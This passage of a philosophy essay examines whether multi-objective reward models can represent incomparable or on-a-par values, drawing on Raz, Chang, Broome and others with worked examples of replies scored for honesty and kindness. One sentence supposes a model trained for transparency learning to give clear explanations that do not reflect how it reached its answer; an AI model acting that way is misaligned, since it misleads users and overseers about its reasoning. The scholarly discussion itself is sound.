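The Pareto order has the same structure as Raz's account of eligibility. Both rule out any option that another available option beats, and neither selects among those that remain. When A-large is unavailable, the Pareto comparison leaves A-plus, B and C as candidate replies about the novel. Someone who thinks of honesty and kindness as Raz thinks of law and music could regard all three as eligible and send any of them.

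The case of friendship and money fits less well. A reward head scores every amount of a value on one numerical scale, so any pair of weights on friendship and money sets a rate of exchange between them. Suppose that two heads score keeping Eve as a friend at 8 for friendship and 2 for money, and ending the friendship for cash at 1 and 9. A weight of more than half on friendship favours keeping Eve, and a weight of less than half favours the cash. If money scores cannot exceed 10, a friendship weight above about 0.53 rules out every offer. But Bradley-Terry scores have no ceiling, and if the money score rises without limit as the offer grows, some sum will be enough at any friendship weight below 1. Weights that protect the friendship still rank it above the money, whereas Raz says that a friend does not rank them.

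If engineers left out the weights, no price would exist. But the Pareto order would then count both keeping Eve and taking the cash as undominated, while a friend would refuse the cash. Trade-offs within a single head would also remain, because comparing policies by their average scores allows a gain in friendship for one person to make up for the betrayal of another.

The scores may also fail to distinguish a direct exchange from an indirect one. Taking a distant job and losing touch with Eve might also score 1 and 9. Raz's friend could accept the job but not the cash, because the cash is payment for staying away from Eve. If the heads score only how much friendship and money a person ends up with, they will give the two options the same scores.

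Two other ways of combining the scores might do better. One is a lexical priority, which compares options on friendship first and uses money only to break ties. No sum of money could outweigh any loss of friendship. Chang suggests that believing in such a priority would express the high regard that Raz attributes to believing in incomparability. But the rule would also reject the distant job if it lowered the friendship score by even 0.1, and would favour spending any amount of money to raise that score by 0.1. It ranks all options except exact ties. Raz rejects such a priority of companionship over money because it implies that people who choose money act against reason.

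A hard constraint removes some options but doesn't rank the rest. It could be a minimum friendship score or a ban on exchanging friendship directly for money, and these two constraints have quite different effects.

| | Ending the friendship for cash | Seeing Eve less for cash | Losing touch over a distant job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz's friend | refuses | refuses | may accept |
| Weighted sum | depends on the weights | depends on the weights | same result as ending it for cash |
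| Pareto order | allows | allows | allows |
| Lexical priority | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Minimum friendship score of 5 | rejects | allows if the score stays at 5 or above | rejects |
| Ban on direct exchange | rejects | rejects | allows |

The ban on direct exchange is the only rule that matches the friend's conduct in all three cases, and it can leave the remaining options unranked. But it applies to kinds of action, not amounts of value, so an engineer would have to write it as a separate rule, or train another head to recognise when a person is selling a friendship and discard any option it flags.

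Even the ban does not capture everything Raz claims. If friendship and money are incomparable, reason allows taking the cash, yet a friend never takes it. Raz can hold both views because friendship, rather than reason, requires the refusal. A faithful representation therefore seems to need to leave the pair unranked for someone deciding whether to live as a friend, and to ban taking the cash for someone who already does.

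Honesty and kindness are probably more like the two careers than like friendship and money. A person who softens a verdict on a dead father's novel is still capable of honesty, but a critic who takes payment for praise might not be. A model trained with one head for honesty and another for advertising revenue would therefore be closer to Raz's example of friendship and money.

### Berlin's pluralism and the charge of deferral

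The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that fundamental values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and that resolving some conflicts between them means losing something important. Spizzirri (2026) uses this claim against reward learning in *The Specification Trap*. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which places all outcomes in a single order. Spizzirri argues that if Berlin is right, no such order exists, so no consistent utility function can represent human values completely.

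Spizzirri considers Pareto methods a real improvement because they can leave options unranked. But a system has to act, and it can select one of the undominated policies only by an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. An implicit weighting reintroduces a common measure. If the choice is arbitrary, one can no longer claim that the system follows human values. Asking a person each time does not scale, and it reveals only what people choose, not what they ought to choose. Multi-objective methods therefore "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, where no set of weights resolves every conflict without sacrificing something that matters.

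Berlin's claim about values is not enough to support Spizzirri's conclusion that the options have no complete order. Values can lack a common measure while the options that involve them are still ranked, as with justice and mercy in Chang's example. A utility function can record that ranking without measuring how much better one option is than another. To rule out a complete order, Spizzirri needs a claim about the options themselves, such as Raz's.

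The charge of deferral is still accurate as a description of current practice. Each method in the previous section settles the trade-off through weights chosen before training, a temperature, a threshold or a default of equal weights.

It is less clear that selecting a policy or a reply requires commensuration. If A and B are incomparable, someone who sends B has not thereby accepted a rate of exchange between honesty and kindness. No weights on honesty and kindness make C the best of A, B and C, so anyone who sends C cannot be following a weighted sum, although they might be following some other rule. An arbitrary choice also need not abandon human values. On Raz's account, the role of values is to rule out ineligible options, and any remaining option is consistent with them. Spizzirri's objection to arbitrary choice assumes that a system aligned with human values would always have a reason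 for choosing one option over the rest, which is close to the rationalist conception that Raz rejects.

Spizzirri also concedes that a Pareto frontier can represent plural values, and his own proposal still requires a choice between them. He recommends an "open specification", a system that keeps revising its objectives and concepts through interaction with people. It would settle conflicts case by case, which he calls a way of living with pluralism rather than a solution to it. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why settling conflicts late should count against Pareto methods.

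His stronger complaint is that the objectives stay fixed. A model trained to value transparency, for instance, might learn to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answer. A head that rewards clear explanations would keep rewarding these. Letting users adjust the head's weight, as Shen and colleagues do, would not correct what it measures.

Raz's account gives only limited help with the choice itself, because he describes people choosing among options for their own lives. A clarinettist who takes up music without a further reason lives with the result. When a model sends reply B, the choice may not have required trading honesty for kindness, but someone else has still made it for the person who asked about the novel.

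## Chang: comparable, but neither better nor equal

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) agrees with Raz that some options pass the small-improvement test, but rejects his inference that they are incomparable. She thinks they may instead be on a par, and therefore comparable.

Chang rejects what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two options are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. This is weaker than completeness, which says the same of any two options. Raz denies completeness, but he needs the thesis to get from "neither better nor equal" to "incomparable".

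Chang argues that the thesis isn't true by definition, as it would be if "incomparable" just meant "neither better, worse nor equal". She imagines a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls every other pair incomparable. This philosopher has overlooked equality, which is a mistake and not just an odd choice of words. Our idea of comparability therefore doesn't seem to come with a fixed list of relations, and whether the list has three entries or four is a real question.

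### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Chang's main example compares Mozart with Michelangelo in creativity, which is the covering value. A covering value can also be a list of considerations rather than a single quality. "Goodness as a career", for example, may just name a list that includes salary, interest and time for family. But every step of the small-improvement test has to use the same list. If someone compared A with B for tact and A-plus with A for accuracy, the premises would not support the conclusion.

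The first of the argument's three stages applies the small-improvement test. One objection is that one of the two men is more creative and we can't tell which. Chang answers with a case where ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tries coffee and jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to them than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. People are normally the authority on what tastes better to them, so it is hard to say what this person could be missing.

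She also gives a version of the test that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. It assumes that one extra dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than a philosophical one into better. If a legal career pays so little that it is worse, and its salary is raised until it is better, then at some salary in between it must be neither better nor worse. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would make the switch that the assumption rules out.

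The second stage, the chaining argument, is meant to show that some such options are still comparable.

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Talentlessi is a very bad sculptor, and Mozart is plainly more creative than he is. Mozart and Talentlessi are therefore comparable.
3. A series of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Each differs from the next only slightly, and in only one respect that matters to creativity.
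4. When two things are very different in kind, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot turn them from comparable into incomparable.
5. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor just above Talentlessi, with the one above that, and so on up to Michelangelo.
6. Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, even though none of the usual three relations holds between them.

The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, the chain would be unnecessary, because Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi and Talentlessi with Michelangelo.

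The replies about the father's novel illustrate the same reasoning. D scores 5.2 on honesty and 1 on kindness, while B scores 5 and 8. D is slightly more honest, but almost anyone would call B the better reply, so the two are comparable. Raising D's scores by a tenth of a point at a time, on one principle at a time, turns it into A, which scores 8 and 5, after 68 steps. If no single step can make the reply incomparable with B, then A is comparable with B. If A and B also pass the small-improvement test, they are on a par.

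Line 3 can fail in some cases. Chang compares a legal career that pays $82,000 with a career in hang-gliding. Raising the lawyer's salary in small steps to $515,600, which was then the average income of the richest 1% of American households, might bring membership of a social elite. That is a new consideration and not just more money, so the steps no longer stay within one respect. She suggests either giving the lower-paid versions a little of the new good as well, or building two chains, improving one career while making the other worse, and then comparing the ends. She needs only one example without the problem, though, and she thinks the sculptors provide it.

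### The step that critics reject

Critics concentrate on line 4, which looks like the premise of a sorites, an argument that exploits a vague word. Removing one grain from a heap of sand seems to leave a heap, but repeating that step enough times implies, absurdly, that a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, asks whether the chaining argument is a sorites, and Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also raises a concern about the chaining stage. A defender of Raz could say that Mozart is definitely comparable with Talentlessi and definitely incomparable with Michelangelo, but that the point in the chain where comparability ends is vague.

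Chang first replies that an argument can have the form of a sorites and still be sound. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number we reach by adding ones is natural. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "bald", does not come in degrees, though she admits this may not be decisive.

Her main reply, the third stage of her argument, concerns how people may settle such cases. Jack must put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He knows everything about Herbert's hair and nothing depends on the answer, so he may as well flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, she and Jack don't really disagree. But if Jack says that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denies it, they do disagree, and each can offer arguments. Even if they give different weights to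 the aspects of creativity, they can argue about the weights too. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative", whereas John Broome thinks all such cases are vague.

This is a better reply to Broome than to the defender of Raz. A sorites starts and ends with clear cases, and the borderline cases lie in between. Even if Michelangelo is not a borderline case, some mediocre sculptor halfway up the chain might be, and that would explain why line 4 seems true when it isn't. Chang could apply Jack and Jill's test to the mediocre sculptor too, since people can argue about whether he is less creative than Mozart. But she allows that comparisons of value are sometimes vague, for example over whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards creativity. The defender of Raz may need only some vagueness of this kind along the chain.

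Chang limits line 4 to comparisons that involve balancing one respect against another, because other comparisons follow a rule that avoids balancing. Many economists once held that nobody can measure one person's welfare against another's, but they could still rank one state of affairs above another if someone was better off in it and nobody was worse off. Suppose your welfare is 10 and mine is 9 in one state, while yours is 9 and mine is 10 in the other. Under this rule, the two states are incomparable. But if your welfare in the second state rises from 9 to 10, the second state becomes better. This small change in one respect makes incomparable states comparable, so reversing it would make comparable states incomparable, which line 4 rules out.

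This rule is Pareto dominance with people in place of reward heads, and the same thing happens with the reply scores. B and D are Pareto-incomparable, but if D's honesty score drops by 0.2, B dominates D. The chaining argument therefore can't use the scores alone to show that Pareto-incomparable replies are on a par. It also needs the premise that people can balance honesty against kindness when they judge a reply, and the heads' scores don't establish that.

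The limit is also a problem for the original example. If Talentlessi is worse than Mozart in every respect, dominance alone ranks them, so the comparison at the bottom of the chain involves no balancing. B and D make a better starting point because D is ahead on honesty, so anyone who calls B better overall must think B's kindness outweighs that lead.

### What parity adds to a gap

So far, parity is only what remains once the usual three relations and incomparability are ruled out. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives a positive account that starts from the difference in value between two options. If the options are incomparable, there is no such difference, not even a difference of zero. If there is a difference, we can ask whether it favours one option and whether it is greater than zero.

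| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is it greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | yes | yes |
| Equally good | no | no |
| On a par | no | yes |

With lengths, the last row is impossible, because any difference greater than zero makes one thing longer. Chang thinks it is possible with values, because they have qualities as well as amounts. Lemon sorbet is tart and refreshing, while apple pie is sweet and comforting. The difference in tastiness between them is not zero, yet it may favour neither dessert.

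On her account, two options are on a par if they have very different qualities and are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet and a generous slice of pie fail the second condition, but a normal bowl and a normal slice may meet it. A neighbourhood is something like a grade. Two essays that both deserve a B are in the same neighbourhood, but one may still be better than the other, so only some pairs of B essays are on a par.

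Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, say the practical effect of parity is that a minor improvement does not make either option better than the other, but a major one would. A-large, for example, scores 9.5 on honesty and 6 on kindness. Someone who could rank neither A nor A-plus against B might well judge A-large better than B, because it is far more honest and only a little less kind. However honest A-large becomes, the Pareto order can't rank it above B unless its kindness also reaches 8.

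Sensitivity to major improvements does not distinguish parity from incomparability. Raz could also accept that a large enough improvement makes a career in law better than one in music, even if the original careers are incomparable. The difference is that if the original careers are on a par, they are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

Chang thinks a rational choice requires a comparative verdict on the options. Raz discusses someone choosing between a pear and a banana that are incomparable, and says wanting the pear can make it rational to choose it. Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, the comparison already included it, and Raz is counting it twice. If it was not relevant, bringing it in changes the question. She also objects to Raz's idea that an option is eligible if nothing beats it. An option may be "not worse" because we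 compared it with the alternative and reached that conclusion, or because no comparison was possible, and she thinks only the first can justify choosing it. Anyone who agrees with Raz that being unbeaten is enough will see less need for a fourth relation.

### Parity is not transitive

Suppose A is on a par with B, and B is on a par with A-plus, but A-plus is better than A. Then parity is not transitive, because A and A-plus are not on a par. Equality is transitive, so two things that are each equal to B must be equal to each other.

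As a result, we can't sort options into tiers so that everything in a tier is on a par. If A and B share the top tier, A-plus belongs there too because it is also on a par with B, but it is better than A. Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that a ranking with tiers could hide such small differences.

Another idea is to give each reply a range of numbers instead of a single score, and to count one reply as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that an interval representation of value is incompatible with parity. One difficulty is that ranges can't represent a case in which a small improvement to either option leaves it on a par with the other. Suppose that A-plus, a slightly better A, is on a par with B, and that B-plus, a slightly better B, is on a par with A. If the top of B's range is at least as high as the top of A's, then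 the range of B-plus, which lies wholly above B's, also lies wholly above A's, so B-plus counts as better than A. Otherwise, A-plus counts as better than B by the same reasoning.

Parity is not transitive, and neither is Raz's incomparability or Pareto incomparability. In the Pareto case, A-plus and A are each incomparable with B, yet A-plus dominates A. Any theory that accepts the three premises of the small-improvement test as literally true, and keeps betterness and equality transitive, will contain a non-transitive relation of this kind.

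### Is there a place for parity in AI?

Chang argued in 2002 that decision theory needs more than the three attitudes of preferring one option, preferring the other and being indifferent, because a rational person can have others. She thought that partial orders would not describe them all either. She now makes a similar criticism of AI. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang described how engineers build a system with several purposes. They may assign weights to the criteria, sample the outputs and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. Asked which of two options is better, such a system can only select one or call them equal. Chang calls the assumption behind this the "trichotomy assumption" (*The Parity Model*, Oxford Faculty of Law). In a 2026 interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, she compares it with a design that could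 not represent equality, which engineers would obviously change.

The criticism is accurate for a reward model with a single score. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang goes further and says that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices", meaning choices between options on a par. Her claim also covers designs that allow for uncertainty, incompleteness or indeterminacy. In her view, a machine facing any of these may flip a coin, but one facing parity should wait for a person instead.

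Chang is right about the Pareto order. It leaves B and D unranked, just as it does A and B, although B is plainly better than D. An engineer could build a different partial order that places B above D and leaves A and B unranked. That order would rank exactly the pairs that Chang ranks and lack only a label saying that A and B are comparable. Whether an AI system needs that label depends on whether parity calls for a different response from incomparability. If an arbitrary choice is acceptable in both cases, the label doesn't change what the system should do.

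*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) argues from parity that machine learning has a limit that better technology cannot remove. Training requires an objective function, which reduces everything good or bad about a result to a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so an objective function cannot represent options that are on a par. The reward hypothesis, that one signal can capture any goal, therefore fails for hard choices.

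Goodman extends the argument to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from what they do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building safe systems this way, using a machine that starts out uncertain about human values and learns about them by observing choices. But if Alice finds apple pie and lemon sorbet on a par and takes the pie, the machine will wrongly infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty. She may also have had no preference until she chose. Goodman cites psychological research in which people's apparent preferences depended on whether they chose between options or priced them.

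Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and should be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for algorithms. Goodman reports a proof that three conditions behind many of these definitions generally cannot all be met, even approximately. One requires the algorithm's estimates to be equally well calibrated for each group, and the other two require average scores to match across groups. He concludes that some definitions are on a par and that people must commit to one. But the proof shows only that the definitions conflict. One might still be better overall, or they might be incomparable. To establish parity, Goodman would need to show that the definitions are comparable and pass the small-improvement test.

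The use of objective functions also does not establish a hard limit. A reward model cannot represent parity if it gives each reply a single score. But training can instead minimise a model's error in predicting judges' answers, and "on a par" can be one of those answers. Drago and colleagues already allow judges to answer "incomparable". A model trained this way could give four different verdicts while still having an ordinary objective function. The limit therefore applies to scoring options with one number, not to learning with an objective function. This argument does not settle Goodman's further claim that only people can resolve a hard choice, by creating new reasons through an act of will.

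Wang agrees that current systems cannot identify hard choices but objects to how Chang and Goodman argue for this. Chang does not specify whether she means language models or the algorithms that drive cars and allocate healthcare. Goodman is more technical, but he discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning, and he wrote before ChatGPT. If someone asks an advanced language model about a choice that people find hard, it will probably describe the choice as hard and explain which option does better on which value. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text rather than weighing options of its own, but thinks Chang and Goodman should have addressed it.

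Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices in terms of practical reasons, while machines do not respond to reasons. A driving system might always choose to arrive late rather than take a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, and a human driver would have good reason to do the same. But on Wang's view, the system is not responding to that reason, because responding to reasons requires intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts that are about something.

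The complaint about missing technology is fair but easy to address, since single-score reward models are a specific technology with trichotomy built in. The objection about reasons counts against Chang's claim that machines should face hard choices themselves, but it matters less if the system only has to detect that a person is facing one. A program can report that a chess position is drawn without having any reason to want to win. The Oxford project mostly has the more modest aim of detecting hard choices. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes it as a one-year study with simplified models, in which a recruitment system would flag a hard choice so that the hiring committee could decide.

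Even a system that only flags hard choices would have to learn which pairs are on a par, and Laitinen and Sahlgren expect this to be difficult. A dataset needs only one number per person, their height, to determine who is taller than whom. But because parity is not transitive, they argue, training data would have to present it as a feature of pairs, much as it would have to record who loves whom. A thousand replies form 499,500 pairs, so labelling them could become very expensive.

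But non-transitivity alone does not make this necessary. Pareto incomparability is not transitive either, yet two scores for each reply determine it for every pair. A compact rule might do the same for parity, but there is no agreed rule, and one would be hard to find, partly because, as Laitinen and Sahlgren point out, differences in value are not proportional to differences in other features. A tenth car, for instance, is worth much less to its owner than the first. Without a rule, engineers would have to rely on judges to label pairs, and Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably distinguish a real gap from indifference or uncertainty. If A is better than B but the judges cannot tell, every "on a par" label they give that pair is wrong.

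## The positions that deny the gap: ignorance and vagueness

If A really is the better reply about the novel and the judges can't see it, both Raz and Chang have misdescribed the case. Some philosophers think that in hard comparisons one option is better or the two are equal, but people don't know which. Others think the word "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Both groups deny that anyone has found a pair of options for which all three ordinary relations definitely fail.

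### One option is better, and nobody knows which

The ignorance view is called epistemicism. Like Regan, epistemicists accept a complete ranking of value, but they also explain why it seems to have gaps.

Suppose the goodness of a reply is a weighted sum of its honesty and kindness, but nobody knows the correct weight on honesty. Reply A scores 8 for honesty and 5 for kindness, B scores 5 and 8, and A-plus scores 8.2 and 5.1.

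| Correct weight on honesty | Ranking, best first | False premise of the small-improvement test |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.475 | B, A-plus, A | Neither A nor B is better |
| Between about 0.475 and 0.5 | A-plus, B, A | Both that premise and "A-plus is not better than B" |
| Exactly 0.5 | A-plus, then A and B equal | A-plus is not better than B |
| Above 0.5 | A-plus, A, B | Both |

Whatever the weight, at least one premise is false. But someone who knows only that the weight is near a half can't tell which, and may mistake "I can't see that A-plus is better" for "A-plus isn't better". The improvement doesn't help them tell because it is small compared with their uncertainty about the weight.

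Chang's taster, who ranks neither the coffee nor the tea above the other, seems to have all the relevant information. Epistemicists can reply with Timothy Williamson's idea, from his work on vagueness, that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person knows that the tea tastes better only if it would still taste better in cases they can't distinguish from this one. If the tea is only barely better, they don't know that it is, even though nothing about its flavour is hidden. But the taster easily notices that the more fragrant tea is better than the first tea, so the margin must be much wider when they compare tea with coffee, and epistemicists need to explain why.

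The epistemicists' best argument uses one of Chang's own against her. She assumed that one extra dollar of salary can't change a legal career from worse than a philosophical one to better. But if the two careers are on a par at some salaries, one dollar must change the legal career from worse to on a par, and at a higher salary another dollar must change it from on a par to better. Chang therefore needs two borders where epistemicists need one, and hers are no easier to explain. She could say that both borders are vague, but Broome has an argument against that.

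### What follows from "not as good as"

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend completeness by looking at how comparative words work. Their principle, Comparability, says that if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. The condition excludes questions such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two. The principle applies to "better", "funnier" and every other comparative.

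1. "A isn't as good as B, so B is better" sounds valid.
2. If A and B can be incomparable or on a par, it is invalid, because A might not be as good as B even though B isn't better.
3. The inference sounds just as good with other comparatives, including ones built on invented adjectives. It doesn't sound good with relations in general. Nobody concludes that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.
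4. The best explanation is that the inference is valid for comparatives whenever both things can be assessed.
5. So if A isn't as good as B, then B is better, and there is no room for a gap.

An opponent could say that "as good as" presupposes that the two things are comparable, much as "Ryan's Ferrari" presupposes that Ryan has a Ferrari. Dorr and colleagues test this with "might". "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" still presupposes that he has one. But "A might be as good as B" doesn't seem to presuppose that either reply is at least as good as the other, and it would be bizarre to object to it on that ground.

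The second argument needs only the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. Suppose a clarinettist's career only just counts as good, and the same career with $10 less pay doesn't. Suppose also that a legal career is unranked against both. If the legal career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it isn't good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the legal career is ranked against one of the clarinet careers, which contradicts the supposition.

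So no legal career can be unranked against both clarinet careers at the border of "good". Yet anyone persuaded by the small-improvement test should expect to find such a legal career at every $10 step, because the trade-offs are equally hard everywhere. An opponent of this argument can accept an exception at this border, but the argument also works for "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the best", and each adds another exception. The alternative is to deny that a good career is always better than one that isn't good. A defender of Chang might say that a career just above the border can be on a par with a very different one just below it. This is coherent, but it gives up something most people would find obvious. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends incomparability against this second line of argument.

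Neither argument relies on ignorance. Dorr and colleagues explain the small-improvement test by vagueness. They insist that every statement is either true or not, and their position is compatible with epistemicism. When people say that a man with thinning hair isn't bald but isn't *not* bald either, they mean that he isn't definitely one or the other. If "not" means "not definitely" in the small-improvement test too, all its premises can be true without leaving a gap. Dorr and colleagues point out that philosophers who present such cases often hedge, saying that we "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better.

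They also suspect that the small-improvement test proves too much. The chair of a hiring committee may say that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one of them would have had the better CV after teaching one more class. The chair was comparing the CVs coarsely, and objecting that way means switching to a finer comparison. The test may involve the same switch when it moves from comparing A with B to comparing A with A-plus.

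These arguments do not make the Pareto order complete. Dorr and colleagues deny that "at least as edifying and entertaining as" is a genuine comparative, because it is two comparisons joined by "and". Pareto dominance has the same form, since a dominant reply must be at least as honest and at least as kind. The pairs of replies it leaves unranked are therefore not counterexamples to Comparability, and Comparability doesn't determine how to rank them.

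### Broome's churches

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, imagines a line of churches, each more impressive than the next, running without gaps from St Peter's in Rome to a plain gospel chapel. He compares each church with Stonehenge. St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge is more impressive than the chapel. For some churches in between, the question of which is more impressive seems to have no answer. Broome calls this arrangement a standard configuration. It consists of a continuous chain of things ranked by some quality and one fixed thing outside the chain, called the standard.

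At most one church can be exactly as impressive as Stonehenge, because every church above it in the line would then be more impressive than Stonehenge and every church below it less. Equality therefore can't fill the middle zone, which leaves two possibilities. In what Broome calls hard indeterminacy, it is false that a church in that zone is more impressive than Stonehenge and false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church. In soft indeterminacy, neither statement is true or false. Raz's incomparability and Chang's parity are both hard in this sense. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) describes Raz's incomparability as the determinate failure of all three relations.

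Broome's argument against a hard zone depends on his collapsing principle. Under this principle, if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The principle also applies to other comparatives, including "more impressive".

1. Suppose there is a hard zone whose upper border is vague, and take a church on that border.
2. It is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than this church, because that is false everywhere in the hard zone and above it.
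3. It is not false that the church is more impressive than Stonehenge. If it were false, the church would be squarely inside the hard zone.
4. By the collapsing principle, the church is more impressive than Stonehenge.
5. The church is therefore above the border and not on it, which contradicts line 1.

A hard zone must then have sharp borders. Broome finds this implausible, because nobody could detect the exact church at which "more impressive than Stonehenge" switches from true to false. He concludes that the whole zone is vague. His own view still has a sharp border between "true" and "neither true nor false". He admits this is paradoxical but considers it the lesser problem.

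Broome defends the principle with a story about Canberra, where each new suburb takes the name of the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one. If it is false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye, the suburb should obviously go to Exe. Broome infers that Exe was greater. But the story seems to show only that Exe has the better claim to the suburb, which might not require being greater.

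Broome's theory uses supervaluation, an account of vagueness on which a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways, called sharpenings. A statement is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose every weight on honesty between 0.4 and 0.6 gives an acceptable sharpening of "better". The rows of the table above then show different sharpenings, not different guesses about a hidden fact. A is better on some of these weights and B is better on others, so neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is true. But on every weight, one is better or they are equal, so "one is better or they are equal" is true. The premises of the small-improvement test are therefore never true together, just as on the ignorance view.

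Epistemicists object that if usage fixes what "better" applies to, a change in how people talk could make one career better than another. Broome's supporters can reply that this would change which relation the word refers to but not the careers themselves.

### The collapsing principle fails, and Broome tries again

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, calls the collapsing principle dubious, and later critics found clear counterexamples. Dorr and colleagues imagine workers soldering a bronze crown onto a statue. At some moment, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it isn't false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the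 statue. The statue would then have to contain only some of the crown, but the only thing in doubt is whether it contains all of it or none.

Broome accepts another counterexample, from Elson, in his 2022 restatement, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Elson likes to take holidays in large countries, and size makes no further difference to him. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Comparing France with China in the same way implies that France is definitely not large.

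Broome replies that Elson's preference is contrived, because it makes all countries that aren't large equally good. He still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases and counts it as some evidence against a hard zone. A weaker version, on which the favoured option is either better or equal, is consistent with Elson's example and still rules out hard zones, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. The vagueness view may not need any such principle. Elson defends the view without one in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these cases.

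Broome's restatement relies more on gradation. Each church in the line is more impressive than the last, and it seems that each should also compare a little better with Stonehenge. Vagueness explains this, because a church further up the line is more impressive than Stonehenge on more sharpenings. In a hard zone, however, every church has the same standing, since each is definitely neither more nor less impressive than Stonehenge. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive too, because something other than vagueness could produce the gradation.

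Broome then applies the idea to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. Suppose the student stays when a fairly safe route to Britain is open, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous one. This is worse than leaving by the safe route. On every sharpening, either the safe route was better than staying, or staying was better than the dangerous route, so one of his choices was wrong, even if it is indeterminate which. Broome argues that a hard zone can't guarantee this result, because each choice taken alone would be permissible. The argument will persuade only those who are already sure that the student did something wrong and not just something unfortunate.

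### The axioms behind a single reward

Reinforcement learning has its own argument for a single scale, based on the reward hypothesis that Richard Sutton made prominent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of what a system observes and does, and over lotteries between histories. It proves that a single reward function can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

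1. Completeness, applied to lotteries.
2. Transitivity, applied in the same way.
3. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
4. Continuity: if p is preferred to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

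The first four are the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to derive a utility for each outcome. The fifth lets that utility be divided into rewards for individual steps, with later rewards discounted by γ. When a single reply, such as A or B, is treated as one action, the fifth axiom adds little, so the case for a single score depends on the first four.

The theorem assumes that the goal satisfies completeness, so it can't show a designer who doubts completeness that A and B must have scores on one scale. It does show what follows if Regan or Dorr and colleagues are right and the other axioms also hold. Some also defend completeness with money-pump arguments, according to which someone with gaps in their preferences can trade their way to a worse result. Dorr and colleagues assume Comparability in a companion paper and derive further controversial conclusions,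 though they acknowledge that opponents may treat those conclusions as more reasons to reject Comparability.

All five axioms together still allow rewards that aren't weighted sums of honesty and kindness. For example, extra kindness could add less to the reward when a reply is already very kind. The weighted sums used here are one simple form that a complete ranking might take.

### Learning the weight or deciding it

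If ignorance is the whole problem, a designer can keep a single reward and put a probability distribution over its weights. Suppose she thinks the weight on honesty is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The chance that A is better than B is then 50%, and the chance that A-plus is better than B is about 62%. The expected totals are 6.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 6.65 for A-plus. A system that maximises expected reward is indifferent between A and B but sends A-plus rather than B, even though there is a substantial chance that B is better. Uncertainty about the weight therefore doesn't stop the system from ranking every pair, counting ties, when it has to act.

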